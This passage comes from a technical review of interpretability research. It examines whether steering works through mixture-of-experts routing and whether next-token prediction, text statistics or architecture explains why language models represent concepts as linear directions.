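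These figures don't support Athmaram and colleagues' suggestion that steering works better when each concept has its own path. Steering had its second-largest effect in the model with the fewest separate paths, and almost no effect in OLMoE, where every concept had its own path.

A difference in how expert weights are scaled hid one effect in OLMoE. Qwen3 rescales the weights of the chosen experts to sum to one, but OLMoE does not, so the same intervention more than doubles the total weight of OLMoE's experts. At first, the clock-time path had no effect on OLMoE's share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total weight at its normal level, the share rose from 0.04 to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The religion path did not raise the probability of religious words above the unsteered level.

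All these experiments test what a path can do when researchers force the model to use it. To test whether the model needs the experts it chooses on its own, Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally chosen religion expert from one layer. This did not reliably reduce the probability of religious words more than removing a comparable expert did. Other experts may have compensated, as other directions can when researchers delete a single probe direction. No one removed a whole path.

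The results for language are also unsettled. Athmaram and colleagues could not change the output language through expert paths, which fits the finding that the visible part contains little information about language in the middle layers. But *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a method that pushes the middle-layer routers toward experts associated with English or Chinese while the model works in another language. That method depends on some middle-layer experts being more active in particular languages. Both claims can hold if the model uses experts at different rates for different languages but the choice of experts does not determine the output language.

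### Experts that write a single direction

Forcing a token onto an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B does not amount to adding a concept direction, because each expert has 768 hidden units and can write a different combination of directions for each token. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied the opposite extreme, experts with a single hidden unit:

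$$E_i(h) = b_i\,\phi(a_i \cdot h)$$

Each expert takes the dot product of the input with one direction $a_i$, applies $\phi$ (a smooth function similar to ReLU), and outputs a multiple of one direction $b_i$. Increasing an expert's weight therefore adds more of $b_i$ to the residual stream, which is the same operation as steering with a fixed direction.

Ternovtsii and Bilak use a method they call geometric routing. The router maps each token to a position in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose learned positions are closest in direction, instead of scoring experts directly. They trained their main models on Wikipedia articles. These models had only 76 to 84 million parameters, with eight layers of 1,024 experts.

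To interpret the experts, they multiplied each $b_i$ by the unembedding and looked at the ten words it promoted most. One expert promoted "before", "after" and "prior", and another promoted European capitals. They describe such experts as monosemantic by construction, meaning that the design gives each one a single meaning. But by their own count, only about 15% of the experts clearly promoted a single category of words and 65% were moderately polysemantic, so the single direction an expert writes need not correspond to a single concept.

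The clear specialists affected the output in line with the words they specialized in. Moving tokens toward the position of the expert for "before" and "after" raised the probability of words about time on 98% of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321% across all 44. Blocking a single expert for time words lowered their probability by 34% on prompts that involved time. Replacing the output direction of an expert for places lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on other prompts.

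The control for blocking was weak. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but a token uses only a handful of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so the random expert was probably not running anyway. Blocking another expert that the token used would be a better comparison.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also trained a model with an ordinary linear router, and steering worked about as well there, with an increase of up to 293% for words about places. Geometric routing mainly makes the specialists easier to find. The experiment supports a link between experts and concept directions in small models designed with one direction per expert. It doesn't show that the larger experts in models such as Qwen3 can be interpreted this way.

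### Overlapping features inside experts

Dense networks are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Splitting a network into experts could reduce the overlap, since each expert might need to represent only some of the features. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) examined this in toy models that compress many artificial features into a few hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. For a feature with direction $W_i$, scaled to length one as $\hat W_i$, the overlap with the other features is

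$$\sum_{j \ne i} (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

This is 0 if the feature has a direction to itself. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that the study found less superposition in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models with the same number of parameters.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared single experts with dense feed-forward networks in language models, using linear probes that could read only a few dimensions at a time. The fewer dimensions a probe needs to detect a concept, the less spread out the concept is. Athmaram and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that experts are fine-grained specialists that people can interpret, whereas Ye and colleagues argue that only paths have a clear meaning. The two views may be compatible, because Ye and colleagues looked at which tokens reach an expert, while the probes read the activations inside it. An expert could receive unrelated kinds of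 text and still keep the concepts in that text well separated.

A concept that is easy to isolate within one expert may still overlap with many others in the residual stream, because all the experts in a layer write to the same stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the outputs of 128 experts in each of 48 layers share 2,048 dimensions.

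## Whether the training objective explains linearity

Researchers have found concept directions in dense transformers, Mamba, RWKV, hybrids and mixture-of-experts models. One explanation is that all these models learned by predicting the next token. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Linear directions appear in every architecture that researchers have tested.
2. These architectures share the next-token objective but move information between tokens in different ways.
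3. Therefore the objective, not the architecture, produces the linear directions.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion from theory in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They argue that linear structure is a by-product of how a model learns next-token probabilities in different contexts. If they are right, any future architecture trained on the same task should also have linear directions.

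### From the softmax to a direction

Let $f(x)$ be the model's final vector for a context $x$, after rescaling, and let $g(y)$ be the unembedding vector of token $y$. The model gives the token the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big)$$

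The log-odds between any two tokens are a linear function of the final vector. This follows from the output layer alone, so it holds for both an untrained LSTM and a trained transformer.

However, the formula gives a separate direction for each pair of words, while a concept such as gender should have one direction for many pairs. Suppose that a model has only four words and a final vector of two numbers:

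| Word | Unembedding vector | Score in the context (1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 3 | 86.5% |
| queen | (−1, 1) | 1 | 11.7% |
| man | (1, −1) | −1 | 1.6% |
| woman | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.2% |

The difference between "king" and "queen" is (2, 0), and so is the difference between "man" and "woman". In this context, the male word in each pair is about 7.4 times as likely as the female one. Adding (−2, 0) to the final vector reverses both ratios, so the first coordinate is a gender direction that works for both reading and steering.

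The reasoning also works backwards. If the two pairs have equal log-odds in every context, then for every $x$

$$f(x)\cdot\big[(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen}))-(g(\text{man})-g(\text{woman}))\big]=0$$

If the final vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector satisfies this, so the two differences must be equal. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that two differences are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional in every context.

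Real text meets this condition only approximately. An article about chess can make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "woman" more likely relative to "man". A model could represent this with a third number in each unembedding vector, equal to 1 for "queen" and 0 for the other words. The differences would be (2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.89. The objective trains the model to match the log-odds in the text, but whether different word pairs share a pattern depends on the text.

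### A model with concepts but no architecture

Jiang and colleagues describe language using a list of binary concepts, such as whether something is royal and whether it is male or female. Each token corresponds to one complete list of values. A context fixes some of the values and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

In the theory, every context and every token has its own vector, which training can move freely. There are no layers, attention or recurrence, so the results don't depend on how a network would compute the vectors. The theory therefore applies to every architecture, but it can't show any effect an architecture might have.

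The paper's first theorem applies to any model whose probabilities meet one condition, however the model was trained. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in gender, where $c$ stands for the values of all the other concepts. Suppose that the log-odds of the two tokens equal the same constant for every $c$, in every context that leaves gender open. Then all the $\Delta_c$ are parallel within the space that those contexts span. The proof is essentially the argument about "king" and "queen" above.

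The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but they often are not. If rulers in the text are male more often than other people are, the log-odds of "king" versus "queen" differ from those of "man" versus "woman".

The theorem also leaves out contexts that reveal the concept, such as those containing "he" or "she", although a gender direction should matter most there. If both values of the concept are equally likely, the constant is $\log 1 = 0$. Every difference is then perpendicular to all the contexts the theorem covers, so its projection onto their span is zero, and the differences are parallel there only in a trivial sense.

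### What gradient descent adds

The second part of the theory deals with contexts that do reveal the concept. If a context fixes the gender as female, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training with a simplified loss for each pair:

$$L(\Delta_c) = \exp(-\Delta_c\cdot f_1) + \exp(\Delta_c\cdot f_0)$$

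Here $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the vectors of contexts that fix the concept to 1 and to 0.

Many solutions bring this loss close to zero. Let $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_0 = (-1, 0)$. For a difference $\Delta_c = (a, b)$, the loss is $2e^{-a}$, which doesn't depend on $b$. The king–queen difference could grow along (1, 1) and the man–woman difference along (1, −1). Both losses would approach zero while the two differences remained perpendicular, so the objective alone does not require a shared direction for gender.

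Gradient descent would not find this solution from a typical start. Since $b$ has no effect on the loss, gradient descent never changes it. If the two differences start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), they become $(a, 1)$ and $(a, -1)$, with a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{a^2-1}{a^2+1}$$

This is −1 at the start, 0.80 when $a = 3$ and 0.98 when $a = 10$. The second theorem generalises the result by showing that, if the context vectors stay fixed, the cosine similarity between any two differences for the concept approaches 1 as training continues.

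In a third theorem, training also updates the context vectors. If all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the token differences also align with the difference between the two context vectors. This alignment could explain why one direction can be used both to read a concept and to steer it.

Convergence can be slow, however. In the two-dimensional example, with very small steps, $a$ equals $\ln(1+2t)$ after training time $t$. The cosine reaches 0.80 when $t$ is about 10, but doesn't reach 0.98 until $t$ is about 11,000. Real training runs are finite, and many include a penalty that keeps weights from growing indefinitely.

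Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analyses the full next-token loss instead of a simplified part of it, but keeps the context vectors fixed and trains only the unembedding. The analysis starts from the fact that a context can have several continuations. For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might come before "doctor" or "lawyer", but not "run".

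Suppose the context vectors are rich enough for the model to fit the data. For two tokens $z$ and $z'$ that both follow context $j$, gradient descent then makes their unembedding vectors $w_z$ and $w_{z'}$ satisfy

$$(w_z - w_{z'})\cdot h_j = \log\frac{p_{j,z}}{p_{j,z'}}$$

where $h_j$ is the context's vector and the $p$'s are the frequencies in the training text. For tokens that never follow the context, the gap in scores keeps growing, in the direction that gives the largest margin between possible and impossible tokens.

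These two results correspond to the log-odds and gradient-descent parts of Jiang and colleagues' theory. But Thrampoulidis's model does not include concepts, so it does not show that different word pairs share a direction. It describes how an output layer fits the context vectors it receives, whereas a real network also has to learn those vectors.

### Simulations and LLaMA-2

To test their theory, Jiang and colleagues generated data from random systems of three to seven concepts, most of which could depend on one another. They trained vectors with one dimension per concept. For each number of concepts, the average cosine similarity between vector differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, both among tokens and among contexts. The similarity between token differences and context differences was just as high. The first theorem cannot explain these results because the concepts were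 not generally independent, so the results support the role of gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, produced a similar pattern.

The simulation hid random entries in each list of concepts and trained the model to predict the list from what remained. This is closer to the masked-word training of models such as BERT than to predicting tokens from left to right. The results therefore support an effect of softmax prediction in general, not of next-token prediction in particular.

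The researchers also tested LLaMA-2-7B. They averaged the difference between the model's vectors for the same sentences in two languages, and compared the result with unembedding differences for 27 concepts defined by word pairs. The French–Spanish difference was closest to the word-level concepts most related to it, as predicted, although the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. LLaMA-2 is a single dense transformer, so this result supports the predicted alignment but doesn't show that it holds regardless of architecture.

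### Models that make the same predictions

Another line of theory asks how far a model's predictions determine its internal vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace $f(x)$ with $Af(x)$ and $g(y)$ with $A^{-\top}g(y)$ without changing a single prediction:

$$(Af(x))\cdot(A^{-\top}g(y)) = f(x)\cdot g(y)$$

Roeder and colleagues proved a converse in 2021. If two models have the same width and make identical predictions, and one model's vectors span the whole space, then such a matrix must connect them. Linear maps keep parallel differences parallel and linearly separable groups separable. So if one model has a linear concept direction in its final vectors, the other does too, even if one is a transformer and the other is Mamba.

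This is the strongest theoretical support for the argument from shared linearity. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models of different widths and show that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Their theorem could explain why different architectures are alike in whether they have a linear property, but not why they have it.

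Their extension also guarantees parallel differences only in the part of the space that affects predictions. Researchers nevertheless often see parallel differences when they plot the main directions of variation in the whole space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the vectors may happen to span the space, or that the training algorithm or architecture may favour some of the possible solutions over others.

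A further problem is that real models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no linear map approximately relates their final vectors.

In their construction, every token has a very long unembedding vector, and each context lies near the vector of the token it predicts. The model then assigns almost all the probability to its top-ranked token, so the order of the remaining tokens has little effect on the divergence. Changing which tokens are neighbours therefore alters the geometry but barely affects the predictions.

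The paper also found a similar effect in practice, among image classifiers that performed about equally well but had dissimilar representations. On artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that the problem may be smaller in large models. The paper also proves that models that are close by a stricter measure, based on log-probabilities, must have similar representations. Comparing Mamba and a transformer by this measure would be more informative than comparing their overall loss.

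### Middle layers and concepts without a word

All these theorems concern the final vector, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, researchers usually find the clearest linear directions in the middle layers. In one study of a 28-layer model, probing and steering for concepts such as refusal and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. In Lee and colleagues' survey, reports of non-linear codes most often concern the last layer. If the softmax were the main cause of linearity, we would expect linearity to be clearest in that layer.

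The derivation from the softmax does not apply to a middle layer, because the layers after it act as a non-linear output layer.

Concepts such as truth also have no single pair of output words. Marconato and colleagues handle such concepts by adding a question $q$ to a text $s$, for example "Is the text written in English?" The log-odds of "yes" and "no" are linear in the vector $f(sq)$ at the end of the question. To read the answer from the vector at the end of the text, we need a further assumption:

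$$f(sq) = A_q f(s) + a_q$$

It is enough for this to hold in the part of the space that distinguishes the possible answers. The log-odds then become

$$f(s)\cdot A_q^\top\big(g(\text{yes})-g(\text{no})\big) + \text{constant}$$

which is a linear probe on $f(s)$. The objective does not guarantee that $A_q$ exists, because the whole network processes the question in between. The linear formula of Sharma and colleagues, which rests on a related assumption, worked for fewer than half of the factual relations they tested in Mamba and Pythia.

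Another explanation, which fits the middle layers better, is that gradient descent may favour directions because later layers can use them easily. Attention layers, recurrent layers, feed-forward networks and routers all begin by applying a linear map to the rescaled residual stream. They can therefore read a concept in one step if it lies along a direction, whereas reading a magnitude code can take several. Lee and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal that networks tend to use information they can retrieve easily, but call it largely speculative. If the proposal is right, linearity depends on the initial linear maps that all these models share.

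### What else the architectures share

Transformers, Mamba and RWKV share several plausible causes of linearity besides the training objective, which the argument's second premise omits. They all have a residual stream, normalisation, linear maps at the input of each layer, and a linear unembedding. Their developers also train them with similar optimisers on similar collections of web text.

There are also fewer independent cases than architectures, because most mixture-of-experts models are transformers with different feed-forward networks, and hybrids still contain attention layers. Finding truth directions in both Qwen3 and a mixture-of-experts version of it would provide little evidence about whether linearity depends on the transformer's design. Most of the independent evidence comes from the purely recurrent models.

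Older recurrent networks have no residual stream, yet Radford and colleagues found a sentiment unit in an LSTM, so linear directions do not require a residual stream. But small GRUs trained to repeat sequences learned to encode information by magnitude rather than direction. The first premise therefore holds only in its weak form, that every architecture represents some concepts linearly.

Architecture can also matter when the text and the objective stay the same. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, an LSTM learned linearly readable representations of last digits only when it had residual connections.

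### The text as a rival explanation

Language statistics could also produce linear directions without next-token prediction. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. They have no deep network and do not predict text from left to right, yet their vectors satisfy king − man + woman ≈ queen.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives this pattern from words with binary attributes. Let $M(i,j)$ be how often words $i$ and $j$ appear together, relative to what chance would predict. Suppose each attribute multiplies this ratio by its own factor. The logarithm is then a sum with one term for each attribute. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so every other term cancels:

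$$\log M(\text{king}, j) - \log M(\text{queen}, j) = \log M(\text{man}, j) - \log M(\text{woman}, j)$$

This holds for every other word $j$, so the two pairs differ by the same vector. In real word embeddings, the analogy still holds after researchers remove its word pairs from the text. Many other words carry the same information about gender.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend this approach to concepts with an order. They found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, and that years follow a similar pattern. They prove that an embedding of month $k$ should then have the coordinates

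$$\big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi k}{12},\ \dots\big)$$

The first two coordinates form a circle, and the later ones add smaller oscillations. Years form an open curve because they do not repeat in a cycle, and a linear probe can recover the date from this curve. The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

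The circle of months survived in embeddings of moderate size even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequencies vary with the time of year, which together preserve the pattern. This may also be why linear maps are less common for relations such as company and CEO, where fewer other words can supply the missing information.

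This account explains why language models represent some concepts as circles and others as lines. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised form of next-token prediction. If shifting every day of the week forward by one leaves the set of target distributions unchanged, the best context vectors and output vectors have the same cyclic symmetry. The same objective can therefore produce a line for one concept and a circle for another, depending on the text, at least in these models.

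The text and the objective overlap as explanations, because a model learns the statistics of a text only if its objective rewards it for doing so. But next-token prediction is only one of many objectives that do.

### Linear directions under other objectives

Diffusion language models provide a closer comparison with ordinary language models. Training masks a random share of a text's tokens, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps.

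Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They found features with clear meanings in both models and steered them by adding the features' directions to the residual stream. In layer 26 of LLaDA, steering raised the average concept score by up to 0.25 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 in the autoregressive transformer LLaMA-3-8B.

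These results suggest that steerable directions can exist without next-token prediction. They do not show that diffusion produces stronger directions, because Wang and colleagues applied the edit at each of 30 denoising steps in LLaDA but during a single left-to-right pass in LLaMA, and the two models had different training data.

Dream is weaker evidence than LLaDA, which was trained by diffusion from the start, because Dream began with the weights of a next-token model. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that Dream kept the representational patterns of next-token models even after diffusion training.

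Lee and colleagues report that linear probes on the second-to-last layer of two vision models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, predicted attributes such as an object's size significantly better than chance. This supports the weak hypothesis in models that were never trained to predict text, although beating chance is a low standard.

The training task seems to affect where linear information is easiest to read. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared vision transformers trained with different objectives. Like language models, AIM, which predicts parts of an image in sequence, had its most useful features in the middle layers. In most of the others, features became more useful at a steadier rate with depth. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the training objective could help explain why middle layers work best in language models.

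*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that linearity does not require a softmax either. Without this result, a defender of the argument could replace "next-token prediction" with "softmax prediction", since diffusion models and image classifiers still use a softmax. The paper studies networks trained to minimise squared error on objects that vary in shape and colour. It compares the direction from circles to squares among red objects with the direction from circles to squares among blue objects. The cosine similarity $\alpha$ between these directions is 1 if shape has exactly the same direction for both colours.

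For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derive the value that $\alpha$ eventually reaches:

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

$\nu_x$ measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the targets. If the targets have no interaction, $\nu_y = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ for any inputs. If $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, then $\alpha = 0.33$, and the theory predicts an increase to 0.55 with nine hidden layers. Depth increases $\alpha$ whenever concept directions are more parallel in the targets than in the inputs.

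The formula also suggests that next-token prediction is not ideal for producing linear directions. The next token is a sample from many possible continuations, so $\nu_y$ may be well above zero, whereas a clean label can have no interaction.

The network's non-linearity matters too. With ReLU, the result depends less on the targets and more on the inputs, and targets without any interaction no longer guarantee parallel directions. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, two common types of non-linearity never make directions more parallel and usually make them less so.

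They tested this prediction in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, by removing the non-linearity from only the feed-forward network just before the point of measurement. Word pairs for all 18 bilingual concepts became more parallel. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

Parallel directions also appear outside artificial networks. In recordings from macaque visual cortex, Yang and colleagues found that directions for whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs were more parallel in a later area than in an earlier one.

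Networks can thus learn linear directions without next-token prediction. It could still be the main cause in language models, since different kinds of training can have the same result. A broader claim would fit the evidence better, namely that networks tend to learn linear directions when they fit structured targets through a linear output layer. But this claim involves the data and the architecture as well as the objective, so it can't show that the objective alone is responsible.

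### Comparisons that separate the explanations

To find out which factor explains linearity, researchers need to change one at a time. Most existing comparisons between Mamba and transformers change how the model moves information between tokens while keeping the training objective, and often the text, fixed. These comparisons can show that this change has little effect on linearity, but not which of the factors the models still share is responsible for it.

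*Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) comes closer to isolating the objective. Under a controlled compute budget, it compared masked-word prediction alone with masked-word prediction plus prediction of the hidden vectors of missing passages. Linear probes reached similar accuracy with both objectives, although masked-word prediction alone clustered examples of the same class more tightly, while the combined objective spread the representations more evenly. Training lasted only three passes through a modest amount of text, and neither objective was next-token prediction.

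The table lists the main comparisons and the closest available results.

| What changes | What stays the same | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or recurrence | Objective and pretraining text | Truth probes score similarly in Mamba and BTLM; Pythia and Mamba have many matching features |
| Objective | Text and compute budget | Similar probe accuracy in *Predict and Reconstruct* |
| Residual connections | Objective and text | Adding them to an LSTM makes digits linearly readable |
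| Output layer | Objective, text and the other layers | Indirect: directions are clearest in middle layers, far from the linear output |
| Text statistics | Training method | The circle of months survives the removal of sentences with two months |

To test the effect of the objective directly, researchers would train one architecture from random weights on the same text three times, using next-token prediction, masked prediction and diffusion. They would then compare how linearly the models represent the same concepts at the same level of task performance. The existing comparison between LLaDA and LLaMA cannot isolate the effect of the objective because the training data also differ.

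Researchers could test whether the linear unembedding causes linearity by putting a small non-linear network between the residual stream and the vocabulary scores. The last step of that network would still be linear, so the softmax derivation would apply to its hidden layer but no longer to the residual stream. If concept directions in the residual stream became much weaker, the linear unembedding would be an important cause. If they stayed the same, the linear maps at the start of each layer would be a more plausible explanation.

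Marconato and colleagues note that even meaningless strings can have parallel differences if their probabilities have the right symmetry, so researchers could test the effect of the training text with made-up words. They could add two pairs of these words to the text and control each pair's log-odds in each context. In one version, the two pairs' log-odds would always be equal, and in another they would vary independently. If parallelism depends on the log-odds, the differences between the words should be parallel only in the first version. Repeating the experiment with a transformer, Mamba and an LSTM without residual connections would show whether the architecture changes the result.
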